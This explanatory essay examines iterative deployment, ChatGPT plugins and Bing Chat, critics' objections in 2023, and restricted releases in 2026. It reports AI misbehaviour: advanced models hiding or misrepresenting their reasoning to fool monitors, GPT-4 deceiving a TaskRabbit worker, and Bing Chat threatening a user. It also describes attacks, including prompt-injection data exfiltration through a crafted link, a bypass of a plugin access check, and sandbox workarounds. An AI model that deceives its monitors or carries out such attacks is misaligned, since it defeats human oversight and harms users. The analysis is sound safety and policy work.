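OpenAI's gradual rollouts followed a general policy called iterative deployment, under which it releases a system in stages, studies how people use it, and applies the lessons to its safeguards. Microsoft defended Bing Chat in similar terms. Both companies used this argument to justify releasing products while problems such as prompt injection remained unsolved.

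### From GPT-2 to plugins

OpenAI first released a language model in stages in 2019. The model, GPT-2, was the predecessor of GPT-3 and could write coherent paragraphs. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, explains that the company initially withheld the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive social media posts. OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in February. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

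In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that a finding by one of the company's research partners, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could still change its release plan. One partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. OpenAI released the full model anyway. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest version's (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). OpenAI had never specified how serious a finding would have to be to stop the release.

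OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it privately, so OpenAI could not monitor how people used it or take it back.

From June 2020, developers used GPT-3 through an API, while the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing it. OpenAI had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It had limited output length to prevent long misleading articles, but a pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater risk. It ended the API waitlist after becoming more confident that it could detect misuse, but published no figures on how well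 it did so.

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* applied the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one, and that using weaker systems first reduces "one shot to get it right" situations. In April, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) said that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that the company therefore released systems to "a steadily broadening group of people".

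Plugins came out between those two posts. OpenAI said the gradual rollout followed its "iterative deployment philosophy" and would let it study how people used plugins and what safety problems arose. It also invited outside researchers to submit safety tests. In 2019, OpenAI had released a stronger version of GPT-2 at each stage, but each stage of the plugin rollout mostly added users, so the first subscribers faced much the same risks as the last.

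### Microsoft's version

On the day Bing Chat launched, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI had to develop in line with human preferences and social norms, and that "you're not going to do that in a lab" (O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*). The Sydney conversations came later, so Microsoft didn't invent this argument to excuse them.

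After those conversations, Yusuf Mehdi told NPR that Microsoft did not regret the launch, because it had to test with customers to find such failures. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), a republished NPR story, quotes him as calling the failures "literally a handful of examples" among the million people then testing the chatbot. In June, Nadella told Wired that Microsoft had built a "safety harness" before the launch but "couldn't do all the alignment in the lab", according to an Ars Technica article republished by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team.

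Mehdi was talking about finding faults, but Nadella made the stronger claim that a company cannot work out how an AI system should behave without the public. He may be right, but that leaves open how many people should be involved and whether they should be using a finished product. OpenAI had trained WebGPT on the judgements of paid contractors.

### The argument

Taken together, the companies' statements amount to an argument with five premises:

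1. Laboratory tests miss some of the ways people will use a system.
2. The harms from an early release are small and reversible.
3. The developer can observe those harms.
4. The developer changes the system in response.
5. Society gains time to adapt before stronger systems arrive.

Even if all five are true, they justify a public release only if the developer would learn more from it than from a closed trial and the extra lessons are worth the extra harm.

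### What could a closed trial have shown?

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports the claim about laboratory tests. Red-teamers can discover what a system can do, but they are less likely to guess what a seller of fake medicines will want from it, or how often. Similarly, Microsoft had not fully foreseen how many people would use a search chatbot for entertainment.

Many of the other lessons did not require a public launch. OpenAI learned about its length limits by working with a few customers. Microsoft could have paid people to argue with Bing Chat for hours, and a user in India had already complained about its behaviour. Greshake and colleagues needed only mock assistants to demonstrate indirect prompt injection. Rehberger's email theft required working plugins, but it did not depend on how many other people could use them.

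Closed trials have their own weaknesses: the company chooses who takes part, and testers may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, which would help with both problems. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft decided for themselves whom to admit from their waitlists.

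### Small and reversible harms

A company can withdraw a tool that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's browser in July 2023. This is an advantage over releasing a model for download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only through a hosted service. Someone leaked the model 12 days later, and nobody could recall it after that.

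But withdrawing a tool does not undo the harm it has already done. An attacker who has used ChatGPT to read someone's email will still know what it said after OpenAI switches off plugins.

Whether the harms are small depends on whether one measures their frequency or their severity. Most of Bing Chat's failures were unpleasant rather than dangerous, and Mehdi's "handful" among a million testers suggests they were rare. A rare failure can still be serious for the person it affects, and tools that send messages or spend money make serious failures more likely.

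### Noticing and fixing problems

Developers can easily notice some harms. A spammer leaves a record on OpenAI's servers, and people who argued with Sydney posted screenshots. Harms that users don't recognize are harder to notice. After a week of Bing Chat, Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-written answers were positive, but someone who believed a false answer might well have given it a thumbs up.

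Microsoft did act quickly on the problem it could see. Its president, Brad Smith, told CBS News in *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that the company had fixed it in less than a day, partly by capping conversations. Smith compared this to driving, where you slow down when you meet a problem, build guardrails and speed up again. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, complained that the chatbot was no longer fun.

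OpenAI was much slower with the image leak in ChatGPT. Rehberger reported it four days after the company promised "continuous improvements based on the lessons we learn", but even a partial fix took eight months. The leak was the sort of lesson OpenAI said it wanted from real use, but the policy didn't require the company to act on it.

Prompt injection is a harder problem because a developer can learn about it without being able to fix it. OpenAI knew about it before launching plugins, so public use mainly helped the company learn how attackers work and collect examples for training. Until it had a fix, OpenAI could remove the tools that made the weakness dangerous, restrict who had them, or accept the risk.

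Iterative deployment helps little with that choice. OpenAI kept its browser read-only in 2023 but dropped that restriction for Operator in 2025, while the flaw remained. A developer can treat each partial improvement as a reason to give the model more power, and users may end up no safer.

### Time to adapt

GPT-2's staged release lasted nine months, and researchers used some of that time to study how to detect its text. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company did not consider the detector accurate enough to use alone.

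*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research into a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Plugins reached all paying subscribers after 50 days. Rehberger found the image leak in that time, but it was hardly long enough for a legislature to respond.

A company also gains less time by being cautious if others do not wait. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part while OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he planned to publish his version in defiance of OpenAI.

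OpenAI's best reply is that people adapt more easily to many small steps than to one large one. If it had kept GPT-4 and its tools private for several years, people would have had no practice with weaker systems before encountering a much stronger one. The argument is persuasive as long as early releases don't make the stronger systems arrive sooner.

### Does release feed competition?

There is some evidence that releases push competitors to hurry. O'Brien reported that Google had been cautious about conversational search but announced Bard the day before Bing Chat's launch, in response to ChatGPT's popularity. If each release has this effect, society may lose some of the time that gradual release was supposed to provide.

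Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that a developer who tried to anticipate every interaction might take so long that competitors would undercut it, and that it was very unclear where to draw the line. But he still thought Microsoft had clearly not released Bing Chat responsibly, given how many people it would reach.

OpenAI acknowledged this objection, listing "accelerating an unsafe race" among the risks of deployment. It pointed to a clause in its charter about helping other organisations with safety in the late stages of AGI development instead of racing them. In April 2023 it called for effective global governance so that nobody would cut corners to get ahead. But until such rules existed, OpenAI remained free to keep releasing. It could also argue that waiting would achieve little because, as it noted when it launched plugins, outside developers were already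 trying similar ideas.

### Who agreed to the experiment?

Like the computer use beta, plugins could harm people who had never agreed to take part in a test. For example, an attacker could get ChatGPT to read a private message that someone else had sent to a user. OpenAI learned from the release and gained customers, while much of the harm could fall on people with no connection to either benefit.

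OpenAI answered that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops, and that people could contribute more usefully after using it. This argument has some merit, since few outsiders could have had an informed opinion about chatbots that only employees had tried. But giving people a say in future decisions does not mean they consented to the current release, and it does not help anyone who has already lost their data.

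### Where would it stop?

Almost any result can count in favour of continuing. If little goes wrong, the developer has evidence that the system is safe, and if something does go wrong, the developer has learned something it can use to improve the next version. For the policy to have a stopping point, the developer would have to state in advance which results would lead it to withdraw a product or not release it.

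In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that the balance between benefits and harms could shift, "in which case we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment", but it gave no threshold for doing so. It also said that public standards for when to withdraw a model were important, though it proposed none in that document.

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* came closer to an answer. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might limit it to trusted users, or release the AI's outputs instead of the AI itself. The document also defends iterative deployment by arguing that AI progress is continuous. If each system is only somewhat stronger than the last, developers can learn how to make the next one safe by studying the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Anthropic's case for releasing computer use on a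 weak model rested on a similar assumption and had the same weakness, because a stronger model may go wrong in new ways.

OpenAI later described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research and the first author listed on the 2022 lessons, rejected this account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated the care OpenAI took given what it knew then. If Brundage is right, iterative deployment originally included withholding the strongest version of a model while the developer gathered evidence, which is much more cautious than releasing that version and watching what happens.

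### The return to restricted release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Instead of making it generally available, Anthropic gave it to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic had also, for the first time, held a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use an early version widely.

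A footnote in Anthropic's system card states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, so the company withheld Mythos Preview on its own judgement. Another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could have released it on the same evidence.

Anthropic still intended to learn in stages. Willison quotes its plan to try new safeguards on a less risky Claude Opus model before offering Mythos-class models to everyone, and he considered the delay a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic also widened the trial. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people, so the partners had good reason to find flaws before the public got access.

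The restriction on this class of model lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards against hacking and some biological requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers a version with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI faced a similar situation that summer. Its Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Two days later, OpenAI began a "phased rollout" (Ruberry,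 *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

OpenAI slowed the release and limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It warned that the new safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. According to its *Safety overview*, OpenAI also strengthened protections against misuse and harmful actions by the model itself. So by 2026 the policy had a threshold, but OpenAI still released a model that crossed it, after adding safeguards and delaying the release by a few weeks.

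### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that this approach could continue. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

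Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Developers who see such a model behave well in real use may therefore not learn how it behaves when unmonitored.

Keeping a model internal would protect the public from some misuse, but employees would still use it and it could still cause accidents. Mills attributes several serious incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

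Using models only internally would also concentrate their benefits. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* rejects a future in which a few institutions control most of AI's capability, and a company that kept its best models for itself would be moving towards that future. Some people Mills spoke to favoured a compromise in which companies keep the models internal but offer outsiders products built with them for business, science and mathematics.

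## What did critics object to in 2023, and had outsiders already connected models to tools?

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team in 2023, wanted companies to think before rushing to build language models into the whole economy. "Can we pause and think whether it is wise to do so?" he asked, in a remark Willison (2023) quoted that April. Leike called the technology immature and warned of "a lot of correlated failures", presumably because many businesses would depend on the same few models.

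Leike was writing about language models in general, but other critics objected specifically to the plugins that OpenAI had launched on 23 March. Developers had already connected these models to tools, and a common reply was that plugins therefore added little danger.

### The red team's worries

Three weeks after the launch, the Financial Times published interviews with more than a dozen of GPT-4's outside testers. *OpenAI’s red team* (Murgia, 2023) reports that the testers shared a concern about connecting language models to outside sources through plugins.

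José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia, pointed out that GPT-4 was "frozen", meaning it had stopped learning and had no memory. He said internet access could make it "a very powerful system connected to the world". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, feared that plugins would leave humans "out of the loop". He asked what would happen if a chatbot could post private information online, get into a bank account or send the police to someone's house. He wanted much stronger safety tests "before we let AI wield the power of the internet".

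Months before OpenAI launched its plugin product, Andrew White, a chemical engineer, used GPT-4 with "plug-ins" to suggest a new nerve agent. The plug-ins gave the model access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found somewhere to make the compound. OpenAI used the findings to keep such results out of the public version of GPT-4.

The testers had each spent between 10 and 40 hours on GPT-4, but Murgia does not say whether any of them had tried the plugins that subscribers would use. Many said OpenAI had assessed GPT-4 rigorously before the launch, and the company told the newspaper that it had tested plugins too.

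Heather Frase, a tester from Georgetown University, said testing had to continue after release because "things behave differently once they're actually in use". OpenAI made the same point to defend iterative deployment. But Frase also wanted a public ledger of incidents involving language models, like the reporting systems for cybersecurity and consumer fraud. A ledger would have let outsiders see the problems OpenAI said it was learning from.

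### Speed and precedent

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that OpenAI had announced plugins only nine days after GPT-4. In *AI #5*, he sarcastically called this "a clear, safe, deliberate pace".

Mowshowitz (2023), in *GPT-4 Plugs In*, reviewed OpenAI's safeguards. He accepted that the sandbox for code was a real restriction with real drawbacks, but noted that users could get around it with another plugin. He thought the red-teamers had found many problems but had looked for the wrong kind. He also reported that anyone could already use more than 80 unreleased plugins by removing one parameter from a request, because only software on the user's side checked for permission. If so, OpenAI was not properly enforcing the access limit it had announced.

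davidad (2023), an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint the day after the launch. OpenAI had cut its code interpreter off from the internet so that model-written code could not affect the world directly, yet it had also worked with Zapier to offer "over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps". The comparison is a little unfair, since a program with internet access can attempt almost anything and Zapier offers a fixed list of actions. But sending an email is on that list. One person replied that there was a 40% chance of someone finding a way to run code through Zapier within a couple of weeks. E2B soon offered a more direct route with its plugin for running commands on an internet-connected machine.

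People who worried about much stronger AI thought plugins set a bad example. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued since the early 2000s that nobody could reliably confine a system far more intelligent than its makers. In a 2023 interview, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Max Tegmark retold a joke that Yudkowsky had posted on Twitter. In the joke, people used to call Yudkowsky stupid because developers would obviously keep a really strong AI in a box and never connect it to the internet, and now they were laughing and making a chatbot.

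Both men objected that companies were abandoning a precaution before they knew when they would need it. Neither thought that GPT-4 was about to escape human control. Tegmark called it "a baby technology" and feared what would develop from it.

Some readers of Mowshowitz's post blamed the safety community for this. One commenter said that technologists had proposed boxing, Yudkowsky had persuaded them that it would fail, and they had then decided not to bother. The commenter found it strange to complain when nobody had said that boxing "needs to happen". That is an exaggeration, because Oliver Habryka had urged OpenAI to accept the drawbacks of isolation during the dispute over WebGPT. Still, a precaution that might fail against a superintelligence could work well against a chatbot, and critics had spent much more effort on superintelligence.

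A short LessWrong post, *ChatGPT plugins the beginning of the end*, predicted that companies would come to depend so heavily on connected models that "there is no way back". It warned that a few more versions of the model, with the right combination of plugins, might produce an agent that could cause a catastrophe.

### More ways in for attackers

Willison was enthusiastic on launch day, writing that plugins could "obsolete—or launch—a thousand startups" and that they made ChatGPT much more interesting as a general tool. He also built one that let ChatGPT query databases published with his software, Datasette.

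Three weeks later, Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, described an attack on his own plugin. A user installs it alongside another plugin that reads email. The attacker sends an email telling ChatGPT to look up ten customers in the database, put their details in a URL and show it as a link labelled "View most valuable customers". If the user clicks the link, the attacker's server receives the data. Requiring confirmation before actions might not prevent this, because the model only has to display a link.

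Each plugin in this attack could be harmless alone, which is why Willison worried most about the "exploding variety of combinations". With n plugins there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the 12 launch partners' plugins made 66 pairs. A thousand plugins would make 499,500 pairs, too many for a reviewer to check even though they could check each plugin individually.

Willison made two modest suggestions: assistants should show users an email before sending it, and companies should let users see the full text going into the model, so that an expert might at least spot an attack. He was not reassured by filters that stopped 95% of attacks, since attackers would look for the 5% that got through.

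Academic researchers reached a similar view of the wider system that September. *LLM Platform Security* (2023) warns that a platform cannot simply trust plugins, because arbitrary third parties write them. It adds that plugins communicate with the platform and its users in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous.

### Unreliable models with access to the world

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and known sceptic of language models, did not expect them to lead to artificial general intelligence. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in late March 2023, he worried about "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI, by which he meant error-prone software that a great many people used and that could act on outside systems.

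Marcus argued that a system's power to do harm depends more on access than on intelligence: "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". He cited Adept as a company handing out access, since it had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool or API. He also expected criminals to take advantage. GPT-4 had already tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA, and people were now connecting such models to real services.

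This objection applied directly to plugins, because a model that invents a fact in conversation may also invent a date when it books a hotel. The objection does not depend on any theory about superintelligence.

But some tools make a model more reliable. O'Reilly's *ChatGPT, Now with Plugins* describes a test in which the writer multiplied two eight-digit primes and asked ChatGPT about the product. ChatGPT correctly said that the product was not prime, then gave the wrong factors. A calculation tool can fix that sort of mistake. The article concludes that plugins could make ChatGPT more reliable, "but you still have to be careful".

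### People who thought the fears were overdone

One person replied to davidad that the model "is not an agent and has no goals". They said that giving it control over things in the real world could be dangerous, as a self-driving car is, but that the dangers would never include this type of model taking over the world. Another person answered that a model without goals can still play a character that has them, and pointed to Bing Chat's threats against a user.

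A column in The Japan Times (2023) criticised the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The columnist thought that the letter exaggerated what chatbots could do and that talk of killer robots distracted from "more nuanced, real-world risks". The column did not defend plugins, and the pause would not have stopped them, because it applied to training stronger models and OpenAI was connecting tools to a model it had already trained.

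Even on LessWrong, one commenter saw an advantage in the launch. If companies were going to build these systems regardless, the commenter argued, it was better for the models to be visibly broken and teach the public a lesson: "I would rather they break now while stakes are low." Others doubted that the lesson would slow anyone down, and suggested that people might get used to privacy breaches and petty attacks and conclude that AI was no worse than that.

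### Tools before plugins

Researchers had connected language models to browsers and other tools well before March 2023. In May 2022, the Israeli company AI21 Labs described MRKL, a design in which software routes each question to a language model or to a specialised module such as a calculator. That September, Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model trained to operate websites through a browser.

ReAct followed in October 2022. Researchers at Princeton and Google showed a model a few examples in which written reasoning alternated with actions, such as a search of Wikipedia. The model then followed the same pattern on new questions. The method was important for outsiders because it could work through the prompt alone, without access to the model's weights.

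The same month, Harrison Chase released LangChain, a free software library that soon included ready-made versions of these ideas. In February 2023, Meta's researchers published Toolformer, which taught a fairly small model when to use tools. The model proposed tool calls in the middle of ordinary text, and the researchers kept the calls whose results made the words that followed easier to predict, then trained the model on those examples.

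Auto-GPT, a program that gives a model a goal and lets it plan and carry out its own steps, is often mentioned alongside these systems. It came out on 30 March 2023, a week after plugins, so it is not evidence of what existed at their launch, but it shows that independent developers did not need plugins to build agents. VentureBeat's *How prompt injection can hijack autonomous AI agents like Auto-GPT* describes its "quick rise" that spring, along with two similar programs, BabyAGI and AgentGPT.

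The best example from before the launch is a less famous one, a video that Justin Alvey posted on 20 March, three days before OpenAI announced plugins. It showed a voice assistant on his phone that used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API and took its approach from LangChain. The assistant told Alvey that Amy had emailed to ask whether he was ready to submit something. Alvey said to tell her yes, and the assistant reported that it had sent the reply. In the exchange quoted in Willison's description of the video, Alvey did not review a draft first.

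One programmer had thus given a model both private data and the ability to send messages, the combination that worried people about Zapier's plugin.

### A tool loop in eight lines

Alvey needed only the API's text output to do this. His prompt gave an example command, get_emails, and the kind of result it would return. When the model wrote a similar command, his program ran it.

The following sketch does the same with a search engine:

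```python
text = instructions + question
while True:
    reply = model(text)
    text += reply
    if not reply.startswith("SEARCH "):
        break
    text += search(reply[7:])
print(reply)
```

The instructions tell the model to write SEARCH and a query whenever it needs information. When a reply starts with that word, the program passes the rest to a search engine, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. Any other reply ends the loop and goes to the user.

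A developer who wanted the model to send emails could replace the search function with one that sent them. OpenAI's servers would only receive and return text, so OpenAI would not necessarily know that the developer's program had acted on a reply.

Getting such a program to work reliably was harder. A model might keep writing after its search request and invent the results, so the program had to cut it off at the right point. It might also write "I will search for" instead of SEARCH, and the program would treat this as the final answer. Libraries such as LangChain handled some of these problems for developers.

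### Would withholding plugins have kept models offline?

Mowshowitz raised a counterargument to his own criticism, writing that if GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, the danger already existed because "API access already hooks GPT up to everything". Someone replying to davidad asked what plugins made possible that the API did not.

OpenAI made a more limited statement when it launched plugins, writing that "many developers are experimenting with similar ideas". It mentioned these experiments to explain why people wanted plugins, and did not claim that they made plugins safe.

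The record supports part of the argument. Alvey's assistant worked without plugins, and anyone with API access and some programming skill could have built something like it. Developers also kept releasing new libraries. On 8 June 2023, five days before OpenAI released function calling, Willison wrote about a package by Max Woolf that let developers register functions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to call as tools. If OpenAI had withheld plugins and function calling, models would still have searched the web and sent emails.

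The argument was weaker for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. Some outsiders could connect GPT-4 to tools, but until July 2023 OpenAI chose which ones, through a waitlist for developers who wanted to use the model in their own programs.

An existing risk can also grow a great deal. A few hundred programmers with homemade email assistants give attackers few targets, and many of them understand what they have built. Offering a similar assistant to every ChatGPT subscriber is a different decision, even if the underlying loop is the same.

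### What an official release added

Mowshowitz listed four ways plugins could add risk even though the API was already available. Plugins made tools easier for ordinary people to use and trust, and made building them easier and more rewarding for companies. They could also encourage bad habits, and OpenAI could train its model to use plugins well.

Before plugins, someone who wanted ChatGPT to read their email had to write a program or trust a stranger's. Afterwards, they could pick a plugin from a list. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that OpenAI's approval "has a massive effect beyond it just being possible". People who have to work out the connection themselves have time to wonder why nobody offers it and whether it is wise, while those who find it in an official product may assume that an expert has already considered the risks.

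Mowshowitz first assumed that OpenAI had only described the plugins in the prompt, as any developer could. A commenter objected that OpenAI had trained the model to use them, and Mowshowitz revised his post after reading an account by Stephen Wolfram, whose company built one of the first plugins. Wolfram wrote that ChatGPT had learned when to call the Wolfram plugin as part of its final training. Outside developers could not train OpenAI's model this way.

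Early results were mixed, and one user posted an example of ChatGPT failing to use the Wolfram plugin properly. But OpenAI continued in this direction and released function calling in June, so developers no longer had to prompt a model to write commands such as SEARCH. Willison described function calling as effectively the ReAct pattern "with models that have been fine-tuned to execute it".

Plugins also brought ready-made services, eventually a little over 1,000. Mowshowitz noted that people had already worked out how to use the plugins with Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. OpenAI's release therefore increased what the unofficial programs could do, which strengthened the argument that outsiders could already do all this.

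The number of plugins is a poor measure of how many people used them. Altman admitted that most plugins lacked product-market fit, which suggests that third-party plugins attracted fewer regular users than critics had feared.

An official release could also reduce risk. OpenAI's browser could not submit forms and its sandbox had no internet access, while a homemade program had only the restrictions its author added. The launch might have made people safer if plugins had drawn them away from such programs. But the popularity of Auto-GPT, which appeared a week later, suggests that many people wanted more freedom than plugins allowed.

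### The terms OpenAI could have set

OpenAI owned the API, so the counterfactual argument is wrong to treat it as something the company had to accept. OpenAI had already restricted how customers used GPT-3. In 2023 it could have required developers to ask for confirmation before a model sent a message or spent money, or banned unattended agents until it had better defences.

Such rules would have been hard to enforce, since OpenAI saw only the text going in and out of its models. They might still have influenced established companies, which have contracts and reputations to protect, and OpenAI could have closed the accounts of developers who publicly ignored the rules.

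Developers who disliked OpenAI's terms could have moved to Llama, which was by then circulating freely online, but it was much weaker than GPT-4. OpenAI's control over its strongest model therefore gave it some leverage over developers in 2023, and it mostly chose not to use that leverage to restrict tools.

### How the forecasts of 2023 turned out

Willison's warning came true fastest. Five weeks after he described how one plugin might leak data from another, Rehberger showed that a web page could steal a user's email this way. Willison was also right that a complete defence was not close, since developers still had none in late 2026.

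Mowshowitz had wondered how long OpenAI's browser would remain read-only. It stayed that way for 22 months, until OpenAI released Operator. Hendrycks's fear that humans would stop overseeing what models do is coming true more gradually. Operator asked users for approval before important actions, but by August 2026 Anthropic was letting a model approve most of the actions in Claude Code.

People who thought the fears were overdone were right about the products of 2023. Plugins caused no known catastrophe, and recorded prompt injection attacks were still fairly rare in 2026. OpenAI shut plugins down after about a year, contrary to the forum post's claim that there was "no way back", but tool use in general kept spreading.

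The claim that this type of model would never pose an extreme danger is much harder to defend. OpenAI's Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity in 2026. The forum post that raised the alarm had predicted something like this within a few versions of GPT-4, and on that point it was closer to the truth than its critics were.

Marcus was right that access would turn ordinary mistakes into harmful ones, as Operator's misdirected email in OpenAI's tests showed. In December 2025, Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* quoted him describing language models with the same phrase he had used in 2023, and he still considered their flaws built into the technology. But "mediocre" no longer described the best models by 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. His argument about access applies even more strongly to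 such a model, because it can do much more with whatever it can reach.
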